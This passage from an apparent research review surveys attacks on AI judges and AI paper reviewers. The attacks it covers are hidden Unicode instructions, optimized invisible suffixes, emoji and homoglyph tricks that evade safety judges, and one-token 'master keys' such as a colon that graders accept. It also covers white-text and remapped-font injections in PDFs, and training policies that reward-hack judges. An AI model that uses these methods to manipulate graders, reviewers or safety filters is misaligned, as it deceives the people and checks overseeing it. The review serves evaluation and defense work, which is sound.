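None of these studies ran the direct test, which would adapt Zheng's response to a current template and try it on current judges alongside a plain false claim of the same length. RobustJudge includes Zheng's method only as one of its optimization attacks, so we can learn little from it about the handwritten structure. Without that test, low pairwise success rates for automated attacks are weak evidence that a judge would resist a forged section written for its own template.

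## Experiments with invisible characters, look-alike letters and Markdown

A forged template section works only if the judge can read it, so a person who opens the submission can read it too. Invisible and look-alike characters might influence the model without alerting the person, in two ways. Invisible characters can encode an instruction for the model. Unusual characters can also split visible words into unfamiliar tokens, so that the model misreads text that a human reads easily. These effects need separate experiments, because a model that can't decode a hidden message may still misread a split word.

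### Instructions in invisible characters

Graves tested zero-width binary and tag characters on GPT-5.2, GPT-4o mini, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The visible text was one of 30 trivia questions, and the invisible text told the model to reply with a different, wrong answer. An output counted as compliance if it contained only the hidden answer. The system prompt contained no hint, a statement that certain code points were present and encoded an instruction, or the full decoding rules. Each model ran with and without a tool for executing Python code, which produced 8,308 outputs.

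Without hints or tools, no model complied more than 1.1% of the time. With tools alone, the rate ranged from 0% to 11%, depending on the model and encoding. With both hints and tools, the most susceptible combinations reached 98% to 100%. The compliant models typically wrote a short program to decode the characters. Hints without tools had much less effect. Averaged over all hint levels, Sonnet 4 complied in 16.9% of trials without tools and Opus 4 in 6.7%, while the other three models stayed below 1%.

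Which encoding worked better depended on the model. With hints and tools, GPT-5.2 followed about 70% of the zero-width messages and almost none of the tag messages. Opus 4 followed every tag message but only 48% to 68% of the zero-width ones. Graves suspects that the tokenizers differ but did not inspect them. An attacker who doesn't know the model could include both encodings.

Graves also tried a more aggressive hidden message, which told the model to ignore its earlier instructions. Compliance was lower than with the milder message on Opus 4 (23.9% against 32.0%) but higher on Sonnet 4 (59.6% against 43.7%). The aggressive message always came with the full decoding rules, while the average for the milder message includes trials without any hint. This difference makes the increase on Sonnet 4 hard to interpret, but it makes the decrease on Opus 4 more convincing.

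An invisible instruction in a response would almost always fail against these five models if they were used as plain judges. A plain judge receives one prompt and has no tools, and its operator has no reason to explain how to decode invisible text. An attacker could put the decoding rules in the visible part of the response, but a human reader would then notice them. The result doesn't apply to every model, since Qwen3-235B followed instructions written in tag characters in every trial of the homework experiment by Aiersilan and colleagues. The five models are also well behind today's best. A newer model may be better at decoding, but it may also be more likely to treat hidden text as suspicious, as Opus 5 did in the homework experiment.

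The range of 0% to 11% is the most relevant for judges that can run code, for instance to test a submitted program, as long as nothing in the prompt draws attention to the characters. A warning could draw that attention. If a filter detects tag characters, leaves them in the text and tells the judge that they may encode a hidden message, the prompt resembles Graves's second hint level, at which Opus 4 with tools followed every tag message. Graves's hints did not tell the model to disregard the message, so a warning that did so might work, but removing the characters would be safer.

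Graves did not test grading. A model may follow a harmless instruction in a trivia quiz more readily than an instruction to override a rubric, so even the high compliance rates with hints and tools may overstate the risk to an AI judge.

### Invisible characters without a message

Gao and colleagues appended 800 invisible variation selectors to each of 50 harmful questions, or 1,200 for Llama 3.1. These suffixes contain no hidden message. A program found them by repeatedly changing ten neighboring selectors and keeping any change that made the model more likely to begin its answer with a compliant word such as "Sure". Suffixes that worked on one question became starting points for others. Each selector takes three or four tokens, so a suffix adds more than 3,000 tokens to a question that looks unchanged.

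An attack succeeded if the model gave an answer that GPT-4 rated 10 out of 10 for harmfulness, with several attempts allowed.

| Target model | No suffix | Random selectors | Optimized selectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 0% | 16% | 100% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 2% | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Mistral-7B | 12% | 28% | 100% |

Random selectors had almost no effect on the Llama models, so adding many strange tokens isn't enough to change their behavior. The search found particular sequences that changed it, but required thousands of trials per question and access to the model's output probabilities. A student who submits once and sees only a score has neither.

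The same method could in principle raise the probability of a "correct" verdict. Zheng's visible prefix, which worked well on Llama-3 judges, came from a similar random search. An invisible version could therefore plausibly work against an open judge, but Gao and colleagues attacked only old, small chat models. Such a suffix would also be easy to detect, because it would make a one-line answer thousands of tokens long.

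### Emoji inside words

The most direct evidence on disturbed tokenization comes from tests of safety judges, which label text as safe or unsafe. In *Emoji Attack*, Wei, Liu and Erichson (2025) put a space in the middle of the words in 402 offensive phrases, and four open safety judges flagged about 12% fewer of the phrases. The researchers then inserted either spaces or emoji into the words of 1,432 harmful responses. The table shows the share that each judge flagged as unsafe.

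| Judge | Unchanged | Spaces inside words | Emoji inside words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 81.3% | 64.6% | 39.0% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 79.1% | 72.4% | 55.9% |
| ShieldLM | 78.4% | 40.0% | 9.2% |
| WildGuard | 93.2% | 61.2% | 60.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 58.3% | 78.9% | 84.3% |
| GPT-4 | 96.2% | 97.7% | 98.4% |
| Gemini | 91.3% | 92.2% | 92.5% |
| Claude | 97.0% | 97.1% | 97.6% |

The open judges, trained specifically for safety, missed many more harmful responses. The four commercial models missed no more than before, and GPT-3.5 flagged far more, perhaps because broken words looked suspicious. Using a separate small model to choose each emoji's position made only a modest difference, lowering the open judges' average from 41.3% to 36.5%.

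In a second experiment, the attacker could not edit the response and instead asked a chatbot to put emoji in its own harmful answers. The average share flagged by ten judges fell from 62.4% to 50.4%, and most commercial judges were affected too. Claude's rate fell from 59.2% to 47.3% and GPT-4's from 84.1% to 77.5%. But the chatbot wrote new answers for this experiment, and some may have been less harmful or less coherent than the originals. The test with fixed responses, in which the commercial judges resisted the attack, is better evidence about tokenization.

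An innocent-looking emoji lowered detection by most commercial judges, while a hostile one often raised it. These judges evidently responded to what the emoji meant, so tokenization also isn't the whole explanation.

Zero-width characters split words invisibly. In an example from *Unvalidated Trust* (2025), inserting two of them into a short database command raises its token count from three to five and defeats a filter that looks for the original sequence. If Wei and colleagues' explanation is right, such splits should also mislead open safety judges. The effect may be smaller than with emoji, which had a larger effect than spaces, because invisible characters don't add a cheerful meaning.

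### Look-alike letters

Homoglyphs disrupt tokenization by replacing letters instead of separating them. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) repeated a method from 2020 on a detector of AI-written text built on RoBERTa, a small language model. Replacing 5% of the characters, or about 15 per text, let 13% of the AI-written texts escape detection. When 20% of the characters were replaced, 41% of the texts escaped, and replacing more made no difference. Homoglyphs probably work because they turn common tokens into rare or unknown ones that the detector has learned little about.

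Attackers also target filters that screen text before it reaches a model. *Bypassing LLM Guardrails* (2025) applies homoglyphs, zero-width characters, added accents and upside-down text to six systems that look for prompt injections and jailbreaks. Getting an instruction past such a filter and into a judge is harder than evading the filter alone, because the judge must still interpret the disguised text correctly.

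Larger models can often read text that contains look-alike characters. According to *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026), popular language models recognize many, but not all, homoglyphs and treat them as the usual characters. The paper's method searches for homoglyphs that models don't recognize, so that homework questions can be written that students can read but chatbots can't. One is a variant of the digit 7 that people read easily but Gemini failed to identify. However, the test asked about the character on its own, and a model might still work it out from the surrounding text.

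Disguising a forged template can also make an attack less effective. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* cites a test in the appendix of the ChatInject paper, in which Chang and colleagues rewrote a forged chat template in look-alike characters. The attack's success rate on Qwen3 fell by about two thirds, from 54.8% to 17.5%, though an exact-match filter would miss the rewritten markers. Like Chang's random alterations, this test can't separate the effect of spelling from that of token numbers.

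Misreading can help an author when the judge is looking for something the author wants to hide, as a safety judge or an AI-text detector is. It is less likely to help when the judge marks exam answers, because the author wants the judge to find the correct content. Breaking up the words of a wrong answer is unlikely to make it look right, and breaking up a correct one may lose marks. The results for safety judges and detectors therefore probably overstate what an author could gain from a grader. None of these experiments puts homoglyphs or zero-width characters into answers and measures the change in a quality score.

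### Three uses of Markdown

Markdown formats text with ordinary characters, such as hashes for headings and asterisks for bold. An author can use it in three ways, each of which requires different evidence.

A forged heading imitates the judge template, as in Zheng's null response. The heading matters only because it marks a boundary between sections, so the results for forged sections also apply to forged headings.

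An HTML comment can hide an instruction from people. Most Markdown viewers don't display comments, but a judge that receives the source gets the full text. Unlike tag characters, the comment is written in normal letters, so the judge doesn't have to decode it. Its effect should depend mainly on what it says, so the experiments with plain false claims are the best available guide. The comment marks could make the text look like a note from the system, or they could lead the judge to treat it as an attempt at manipulation. None of the experiments described here compares a hidden comment with the same words in plain view.

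In the third use, headings, bold type and bullet points can make an answer look more careful than it is. This formatting doesn't deceive the judge about who wrote what, and many people use it without meaning to manipulate a judge.

### How much judges like formatting

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in Markdown and one in plain prose. The judges could declare a tie, which was the right verdict for every pair. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred Markdown minus the share in which it preferred prose. A judge that never declares a tie would score 0.76 if it chose Markdown in 88% of pairs.

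The scores were 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama 3.3-70B and 0.10 for GPT-4o. The order of the answers can't explain these scores, because Soumik averaged over both orders, and in a separate test the judges' preference for the first answer was at most 0.04.

Markdown may be easier to read, which would make a preference for it reasonable. To check, Soumik asked two people to judge 30 of the pairs. They preferred Markdown 57% of the time on average, compared with 53% for GPT-4o and 73% to 97% for the other four judges. Two annotators are too few to estimate the human rate precisely, but the judges at the top of that range chose Markdown much more often than the two people did.

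Asking for step-by-step analysis before the verdict lowered the bias from 0.76 to 0.60 on Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 on Sonnet 4. Adding a detailed rubric removed most of the benefit, and Sonnet 4's bias rose to 0.73, slightly higher than with the basic prompt.

Newer judges don't all share the preference. In *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, Ballı (2026) tested a much smaller change by putting a single bullet point in front of one of two otherwise identical answers and asking judges which was more faithful to a source. The table shows how often each judge chose the bulleted version.

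| Judge | English answers of 1–2 words | Turkish answers of 16 or more words |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 90% | 65% |

DeepSeek tended to choose the bulleted version for longer answers but not for very short ones. Language doesn't explain the difference, because DeepSeek also chose the bulleted version only 43% of the time for very short Turkish answers. A bullet that looks normal in front of a full sentence may look like a mistake in front of a single word.

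These percentages are less reliable as measures of each judge's preference for bullets. The two versions always appeared in the same order and the judges could not declare a tie, so a judge with no preference might have chosen by position. Gemini's 0% could mean that it prefers text without bullets or that it always picks the same position when the answers are equally good. For the same reason, the contrast with Soumik's high scores for Gemini 2.5 doesn't show that Google has removed the bias.

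Formatting also affects scores on public benchmarks. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) measured how sensitive a QwQ-32B judge was to formatting on Arena-Hard-Auto and adjusted its scores accordingly. The adjusted scores still had an 81% correlation with the original ranking, but they were much closer together, so formatting had made the judge's scores look more precise than they were.

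Markdown formatting doesn't always help a text's author. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 responses, half of them harmful, in different styles. A human annotator confirmed that the rewriting hardly ever changed whether a response was harmful. All four safety judges in the study were slightly more accurate when the responses became bulleted lists, perhaps because a clear list makes harmful steps easier to spot. When the responses became stories, the HarmBench judge missed 36% of the harmful ones, up from 12%, and ShieldGemma missed 70%, up from 50%. For HarmBench, that is 12 more misses among the 50 harmful responses.

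Formatting is therefore an easy but limited way for an author to get a better score. Soumik's pairs had equal content, so a small preference could decide the verdict. The results don't show that Markdown would make a judge prefer a wrong answer to a right one. An operator also can't treat every well-formatted answer as an attack.

### A colon as a complete answer

Some judges accept responses that begin like an answer but contain nothing else. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025) discovered this when a training run collapsed. The policy had stopped solving problems and wrote only short openers, such as "Solution", which the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept marking as correct.

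They then submitted ten such strings, which they call master keys, as complete answers to questions from five test sets. Four were a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The other six were "Solution", its equivalents in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish, and two phrases that introduce reasoning. The judges had the reference answer and only had to check whether the response matched it. The table shows how often they accepted the strings as matches on grade-school problems (GSM8K) and harder competition problems (MATH), and the average over all ten strings and five test sets.

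| Judge | Colon, GSM8K | "Solution", GSM8K | Colon, MATH | "Solution", MATH | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 89.2% | 82.2% | 91.7% | 88.5% | 80.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 90.8% | 90.5% | 86.6% | 88.6% | 66.8% |
| GPT-4o | 24.4% | 40.1% | 10.0% | 35.9% | 14.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.1% | 25.4% | 29.6% | 31.0% | 12.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 53.6% | 32.2% | 12.4% |
| GPT-o1 | 16.9% | 29.3% | 6.4% | 9.9% | 6.0% |

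Escaping delimiters or training judges to resist injected commands would not help against a colon, because it neither imitates a delimiter nor gives an instruction. Using a larger model did not reliably help either. Among the Qwen2.5 models, those with 7 to 14 billion parameters combined fairly low error rates with good accuracy on normal answers, while the 32- and 72-billion-parameter models accepted the strings more often. The smallest model accepted the fewest, but its verdicts on normal answers were nearly useless.

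Removing the question from the prompt, so that the judge received only the response and the reference answer, cut Qwen2.5-72B's average error rate from 87.6% to 0.0% on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. On a set of general reasoning questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. A capable judge may solve the problem itself, find that the reference answer is right, and report this instead of checking the response. That would also explain why some larger models did worse.

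Reasoning before the verdict gave mixed results. When the judge wrote out its reasoning five times and took a majority vote, Qwen2.5-72B's overall rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9%, but Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 12.6% to 40.4%. Reasoning helped GPT-5.4 mini more reliably in Gros and Gleave's study, perhaps because that model used it to compare the response with the reference.

Zhao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter judge to reject the master keys. They took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labeled these sentences as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The judge accepted the master keys 0.1% of the time on average, although none of them appeared in the added data. Its agreement with human graders was as high as GPT-4o's.

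### Later tests of the master keys

In 2026, Lyu and colleagues tested seven open judges on 471 maths problems. One small verifier accepted a single opening curly brace on 63% of the problems and an opener announcing a thought process on 61%. The model it was trained from accepted them on only 13% and 37%, but was also less accurate on ordinary answers. Training a judge to verify answers can therefore make it both more accurate and easier to fool. Another small verifier, xVerify, accepted each of the 14 test strings on at most 0.4% of problems, and the newer Qwen3.6-35B accepted essentially only one of the strings.

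Acceptance rates for the same model can differ widely between setups. Qwen2.5-7B accepted the thought-process opener on 86% of the problems in Lyu's test, but on only 24% of the MATH problems in Zhao's. The judge prompts and the problems both differed, so either could explain the gap.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatic graders. One later study searched for new master keys among the tokens that a judge tends to produce. It found strings with error rates above 90% in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and test set, which Gupta and Joshi treat as an upper bound. With more realistic tokens appended to a response, the rates were 27.5% to 58% for judges based on Llama and at most 23% for those based on Qwen and Gemma.

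In another study in the review, judges that write out a verdict were fooled by simple patterns in up to 77.9% of cases, while classifiers that directly output a score stayed robust.

A policy can learn to exploit these weaknesses during training without an attacker. In Zhao's collapsed run, 94% of the outputs eventually consisted of the thought-process opener. In another study that Gupta and Joshi review, 5 of 10 training runs on MATH problems collapsed, mostly into empty outputs that the judge accepted. Lyu's control runs showed that not every run collapses.

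Lyu and colleagues tested only open judges, so the rates for closed models still come from GPT-4o, GPT-o1 and Claude Sonnet 4. Given the improvement from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3.6, current closed models are probably also much harder to fool with a colon. An operator can test this directly, at little cost, by submitting a blank space, a colon and the word "Solution" to a judge on a few hundred questions and counting the passes.

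## Experiments with hidden text in papers reviewed by AI

An author can hide an instruction in a PDF using ordinary letters, for example by making them white on a white page. In 2024, researchers were already testing hidden instructions on AI reviewers, which are judges that read a scientific paper and write a review with a score. More studies followed after *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) reported such instructions in 18 real manuscripts. The measured effects on scores range from zero to almost 4 points on a ten-point scale.

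### How a PDF can show one text and yield another

A PDF page is a list of drawing commands. A command for text gives a position, a font and a series of character codes, and the font supplies a shape, or glyph, for each code. A PDF viewer draws the glyphs, while a text extractor ignores them and works out which Unicode character each code stands for. The extractor first looks for a translation table in the file, then tries to infer the character from the glyph's name, and as a last resort treats the code itself as the character. Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, point out that the PDF standard doesn't require the extracted characters to match the drawn glyphs. The separation has legitimate uses, since it lets people search and copy text in unusual fonts.

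The simplest tricks add text that nobody can see. The letters can be white or tiny, lie under a picture or beyond the edge of the page, or belong to a layer that the PDF viewer doesn't display. A PDF setting can also make letters invisible by leaving them neither filled nor outlined. An extractor that reads the drawing commands without checking visibility returns the text in all these cases.

Other tricks leave all the text on the page visible. An author can attach replacement text to a passage in a PDF, so that the page shows "SAFE" while some extractors return "FRAUD". The commands in the file can also follow a different order from the one people read in, so an extractor that follows the file's order may join the wrong parts of a two-column page.

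An attacker can alter either of two tables associated with a font. The first is the table that extractors use to translate character codes into text. In Liu and Ming's example, the code for R still draws an R, but the altered table makes the extractor read it as A. The second is the font's own table, which assigns a glyph to each code. *Invisible Prompts, Visible Threats* (2025) describes fonts in which the code for "a" draws a "b" or any other shape the attacker chooses. An author can store an instruction to the AI reviewer as ordinary character codes that the font displays as a copyright notice. Since a font gives each code only one shape, the author needs several fonts if the same hidden letter has to look like different visible ones. The reader sees normal black type, so a search for white or tiny text would find nothing.

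Liu and Ming tested 25 such tricks on 16 PDF programs, and each trick worked on at least one program. Nine worked on Adobe Acrobat and 22 on the open-source library PDFium. The altered translation table worked on all six programs that only extract or convert text, but replacement text worked on none of them. An author who doesn't know which software the reviewer uses may therefore pick a trick that has no effect.

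### Extracting text or reading the page as an image

A program can instead convert each page to an image and read it with a vision model or character-recognition software. This method doesn't pick up white letters, and it reads text in a remapped font only as the copyright notice.

Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, put white text and tiny text above the title in a conference template and checked which tools passed them on. ChatGPT's website and the extraction library PyMuPDF passed on both texts. The document reader Mistral OCR also did when it received the PDF itself, but it missed both when it received an image of the page. Gemini's website missed both as well.

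Collu, Salviati and colleagues (2025) got a different result with Gemini in *Publish to Perish*. They uploaded full papers and asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether a word from their hidden text appeared in the PDF, and it answered yes. The length of the files may explain the difference. Liu and Ming found a web service that ignored hidden text in short PDFs but read it in longer ones, probably because it switched from processing page images to extracting text. If Gemini's website did the same in 2025, a short template and a full paper would give different results.

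Customers usually can't see which method a service uses. Liu and Ming sent their documents to seven commercial services, and each service repeated or acted on the altered text for 12 to 21 of the 25 tricks. A trick counted if it worked in at least one of ten calls, but most that counted worked in at least eight. The models never gave the false answers in 1,260 control runs without the tricks. Because the documents contained false facts rather than instructions, the results show that hidden text reaches the models but don't show whether an AI reviewer would obey hidden instructions.

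Using images doesn't prevent manipulation either. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI reviewers, describes a benchmark in which altering only a paper's figures changed its scores.

### Average scores in four studies

In the largest experiment, *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) used a remapped font to hide an order in 1,441 papers from two machine learning conferences. The order was to ignore earlier instructions, be positive and mention no negatives. *Give a Positive Review Only* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) copied four prompts from real manuscripts and put them in tiny white letters at the bottom of the last page of 100 papers. Collu and colleagues put their own prompts in tiny white text on the first page of 26 rejected papers. *Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) hid text after the conclusion of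 50 rejected papers and compared several reviewing systems, including its own, MLR.

All scores in the table are out of 10. A range gives the lowest and highest averages among the wordings tested.

| Study | Papers | Reviewer | Score without hidden text | Score with hidden text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | 1,441 | GPT-5-mini | 6.86 | 7.21 |
| Zhou and colleagues | 100 | GPT-5 | 5.73 | 5.78 to 6.97 |
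| Zhou and colleagues | 100 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.03 | 6.92 to 8.94 |
| Zhou and colleagues | 100 | DeepSeek-V3 | 7.06 | 7.73 to 9.86 |
| Zhou and colleagues | 100 | gpt-oss-20b | 6.07 | 6.96 to 9.61 |
| Collu and colleagues | 26 | GPT-4o | 7.93 | 9.01 to 9.79 |
| Collu and colleagues | 2 | o3 | 6.40 | 8.22 to 9.39 |
| Collu and colleagues | 2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.23 | 7.78 to 8.19 |
| Teo and colleagues | 50 | MLR, using Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.44 | 6.70 |
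| Teo and colleagues | 50 | AI Reviewer, using an OpenAI model | 6.68 | 8.00 |
| Teo and colleagues | 50 | AgentReview, using an OpenAI model | 5.68 | 6.11 |

No wording was best for every model. A prompt that combined an order to ignore earlier instructions with a recommendation to accept raised DeepSeek's average score by 2.80 points but GPT-5's by only 0.20. A long list presented as official review requirements raised GPT-5's average more, by 1.24 points. Zhou and colleagues suspect that GPT-5 learned in training to recognize the phrase about ignoring instructions. They also had a model rewrite the prompt for up to three rounds, using the reviews as feedback. Gemini and DeepSeek then gave nearly every paper a 10, while GPT-5 averaged at most 6.99. The average from gpt-oss-20b rose from 6.07 to as much as 9.95, the largest gain in these four studies.

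### Whether simple hidden prompts work

Keuper concluded in 2025 that very simple injections are highly effective. That same year, Collu and colleagues tested five prompts from real manuscripts on GPT-4o and found no measurable effect (p = 0.83). Both results can be right because the two experiments differ so much.

Collu's test of the real prompts used only two papers. A conference had rejected both, but GPT-4o had already given them average scores of 8.3 and 8.0, so it was going to review them positively even without a hidden request. Collu's own prompts worked much better. Collu and colleagues phrased the request as a user preference or told the model to play a reviewer who wants to accept the paper, and they began each prompt with an imitation of the marker that opens a user's message. That marker may explain much of the prompts' success. When they removed it from another hidden prompt,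 meant to get Cyrillic letters into the review, the success rate fell from at least 90% to at most 5% on both papers. They didn't report the same comparison for the prompts that raised scores.

Keuper ran ten models on 1,000 papers and measured the share that received a 6 or higher (at least "borderline accept" on the conference's scale). The injection raised this share from 54% to 100% for GPT-5-mini and from 94% to 100% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Human reviewers had given such scores 43% of the time. The injection hardly affected three models, but they also failed to follow the required rating scale in most of their reviews.

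In this main trial, however, Keuper's program put a sentence praising the paper and asking for high scores at the very start of the user's message, before the extracted text, rather than hiding it in a PDF. A genuine request from the user would appear in the same place, and nothing showed that the sentence came from the paper's author. The 100% result is therefore better evidence that models obey their users than that they obey hidden text.

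Two other studies tested the same model, GPT-5-mini, with text inside the paper, and both found much smaller effects. Zhu's experiment found a rise of 0.35 points. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a hidden order raised the score of only 10% to 20% of the papers that GPT-5-mini had originally scored below 8. The wording of the text also differed between studies, so its position may not be the only reason for the smaller effects.

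### Twelve models and one remapped font

For a benchmark published in May 2026, Li, Xiong and colleagues used a remapped font to place one instruction at the top of each of 898 papers from three conferences. A person would see a harmless notice there, but the extracted text was a command for the model to ignore previous instructions and give only a positive review. The table shows, for seven of the twelve models, how often the score rose among papers the same model had first scored below 8.

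| Model | NeurIPS 2022 | ICLR 2023 | ICLR 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 96.4% | 91.9% | 25.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.1% | 76.0% | 74.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 78.6% | 73.6% | 75.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 78.4% | 52.6% | 35.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 20.2% | 10.2% | 14.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.0% | 8.0% | 7.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.0% | 13.3% | 8.8% |

OpenAI's newer models resisted hidden text far better than GPT-4o-mini, but age alone doesn't explain the differences. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, from May 2026, was as easy to influence as a Gemini model from the year before. It is also the newest reviewer in any of these experiments, so the results are little evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

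The low rates may partly reflect chance. Li, Xiong and colleagues chose papers for their low scores, so some could score higher in a second run without any attack, even at the least random setting. Scoring a copy of each paper with a harmless hidden sentence would have given a baseline.

The percentages are also based on different numbers of papers. GPT-5.4 scored nearly every paper below 8, while Llama 3.3 scored only 3% to 7% below 8. Llama's 100% success rate at two of the conferences therefore comes from a few papers.

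### Placement and repetition

An author can choose where to hide an instruction in a long input. Models tend to give more weight to the beginning and end of a long text than to the middle, so the instruction should work best in those places.

Zhu's results fit this prediction, but the differences are small. GPT-5-mini scored 62.7% of papers an 8 when the instruction was on the first page, 61.1% when it was on the last, and 59.2% when it was in the middle. Placement mattered much more in Li's benchmark. Among roughly 80 papers that Gemini 3 Flash had scored below 8, the instruction raised the scores of 91.1% when placed at the bottom of the paper, 73.4% at the top and 58.2% in the middle.

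Zhou and colleagues found that the position of the hidden text made little difference on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which gave average scores of 8.97, 8.90 and 8.94 for text at the beginning, middle and end. They used the wording that worked best on that model, and it may have been strong enough to work in any position. Position could matter more for a weaker instruction.

Repeating the instruction didn't raise scores further. Zhu's average score went from 7.29 with three copies to 7.25 with nine, and in Li's test nine copies did slightly worse than one. Repetition did help when Collu and colleagues tried to make GPT-4o mention an irrelevant theorem. Putting the request on every page instead of only the first raised the success rate from 5% to 80% on one paper and from 65% to 88% on another. Extra copies may help when a model often misses a request, but not when it detects the request and gives it little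 weight.

A demand for a specific score was more effective than a general request for praise. In Zhu's main experiment, GPT-5-mini never gave a 10, with or without the general request. With a hidden demand for a 10, it gave that score to 30% of papers, and the older GPT-4o-mini gave it to nearly 57%. In Li's test, the same demand raised the score Gemini 3 Flash gave to every paper.

### Why the effect sizes disagree

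Much of the disagreement comes from the scores papers receive without an attack. GPT-5-mini already gave Zhu's papers an average of 6.86, compared with 5.70 from human reviewers. If the hidden text had raised every paper's score to 8, the average would have risen by 1.14 points, and the actual increase of 0.35 was about 30% of that. Keuper also tried the opposite injection, which called the paper bad and asked for low scores. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, it reduced the share of papers scoring 6 or higher from 94% to 0%, while the positive version could raise that share by at most 6 percentage points.

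Results also depend on the threshold for success. A paper with a score of 6 counts as accepted in Keuper's study but as low-scoring in Li's. The ICLR scale has no 7, so any increase from 6 takes a paper to at least 8. *When Reject Turns into Accept* (2025), which assembled 200 papers for such tests, proposes a measure that weights a change from rejection to acceptance much more heavily than a small rise in score.

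The reviewer's own prompt can affect scores more than the hidden text does. Zhu and colleagues normally gave GPT-5-mini a sample paper for each possible score and told it to be critical. Without the samples, the share of ICLR papers that received an 8 rose from 50% to 66%. When they told the model to act as the harshest member of the committee, the share fell to 7%. Based on the published distributions, the average scores were about 6.8 with samples, 7.3 without them and 5.8 for the harsh reviewer. Both changes are larger than the 0.35-point change from the injection, so studies that use the same model with different prompts can have very different baseline scores.

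Some reviewing systems also drop part of the paper. MLR splits off the appendix, and its main reviewing agent reads at most ten pages of the remaining text. An instruction at the bottom of the last page, where Zhou and colleagues put theirs, would usually end up in the appendix and never reach that agent. LLM-Review, another system in Teo's comparison, truncates long papers, but the attack text after the conclusion evidently reached it often enough to make its reviews much more positive. GPT-4.1 estimated a score from the text of each review, and the average rose from 6.88 before the attack to 9.30 after it. When an attack fails, a researcher has to check whether the model resisted the instruction or never received it. Collu and colleagues checked by asking the models about the hidden text.

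An average can also hide opposite reactions. MLR's own scores rose by 0.26 points on average, but the changes had a standard deviation of 1.85. In 8 of the 50 cases, the system noticed the hidden text, and it treated most of these as serious ethical violations. If, for example, those 8 papers had each lost 4 points and the other 42 had each gained 1.1, the average would have risen by about 0.3. An author who hid text in a paper would then be risking a large loss for a likely but small gain.

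Teo and colleagues attribute the detections partly to the input format. Claude received each page as both text and an image, and the instruction appeared only in the text. A model could detect this mismatch, but MLR missed it in 42 of 50 papers, so supplying both versions is not enough by itself.

### What concealment adds

Hiding an instruction can't make it more persuasive to an AI reviewer that receives only extracted text, because hidden and visible letters arrive as the same characters. The effect on the score depends on the words, their position and the model. Hiding the instruction keeps human readers from noticing it, and an open demand for a good review would embarrass its author.

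None of the experiments described here compares scores for the same instruction in hidden and visible form. The closest comparison is with visible changes to the writing. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* describes one study in which rewriting that preserved a paper's meaning raised scores by an average of 1.21 points across three AI reviewers, and another in which the gain was 0.45 points. Both exceed the 0.35 points in Zhu's experiment, though the models and papers differ. Rewritten prose also contains no instruction that a filter or a suspicious reader could find.

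### From an AI review to a decision

No human edited the model's reviews in these experiments. Collu and colleagues assume an "honest-but-lazy" reviewer who uploads the PDF and copies most of the answer. A more careful reviewer might lower an implausible score, add weaknesses from their own reading, or become suspicious of a review without any criticism. The results don't show how much of the inflation would remain after such changes.

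Conferences also combine scores from several reviewers. If only one of four reviewers relies on an AI model, raising that reviewer's score by 0.35 points raises the paper's average by about 0.09, and raising it by 2.80 points raises the average by 0.70. The smaller increase would rarely change the decision, but the larger one could decide a borderline case. This calculation assumes that the other reviewers don't change their scores after reading the inflated review, though in practice they may.

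A review's written comments could influence a decision even if the score stays the same. In Li's benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5's scores seldom rose when hidden text was added, but it listed fewer weaknesses for 38% to 41% of the low-scoring papers. The number of weaknesses probably varies from one review to the next anyway, and the published measure counts only decreases. Without the share of reviews that listed more weaknesses, it's unclear whether the hidden text softened the reviews at all.

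## What has been found in real use

Researchers and journalists have found hidden instructions in real manuscripts, and conference organizers have planted their own to catch reviewers who use AI. These cases show what people try and what deployed models read. They rarely show whether the instruction changed a score, because nobody knows what the same text would have scored without it.

### Requests for praise in manuscripts

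In July 2025, Nikkei Asia's news investigation *'Positive review only'* (2025) found hidden prompts asking AI tools for good reviews in 17 papers on arXiv, where researchers post papers before formal peer review. The journal *Nature* independently found 18, according to Smithsonian magazine. Nikkei linked its papers to 14 institutions in eight countries, and *Nature* linked its papers to 44 institutions in 11 countries. The institution and country counts probably differ because Nikkei counted only lead authors.

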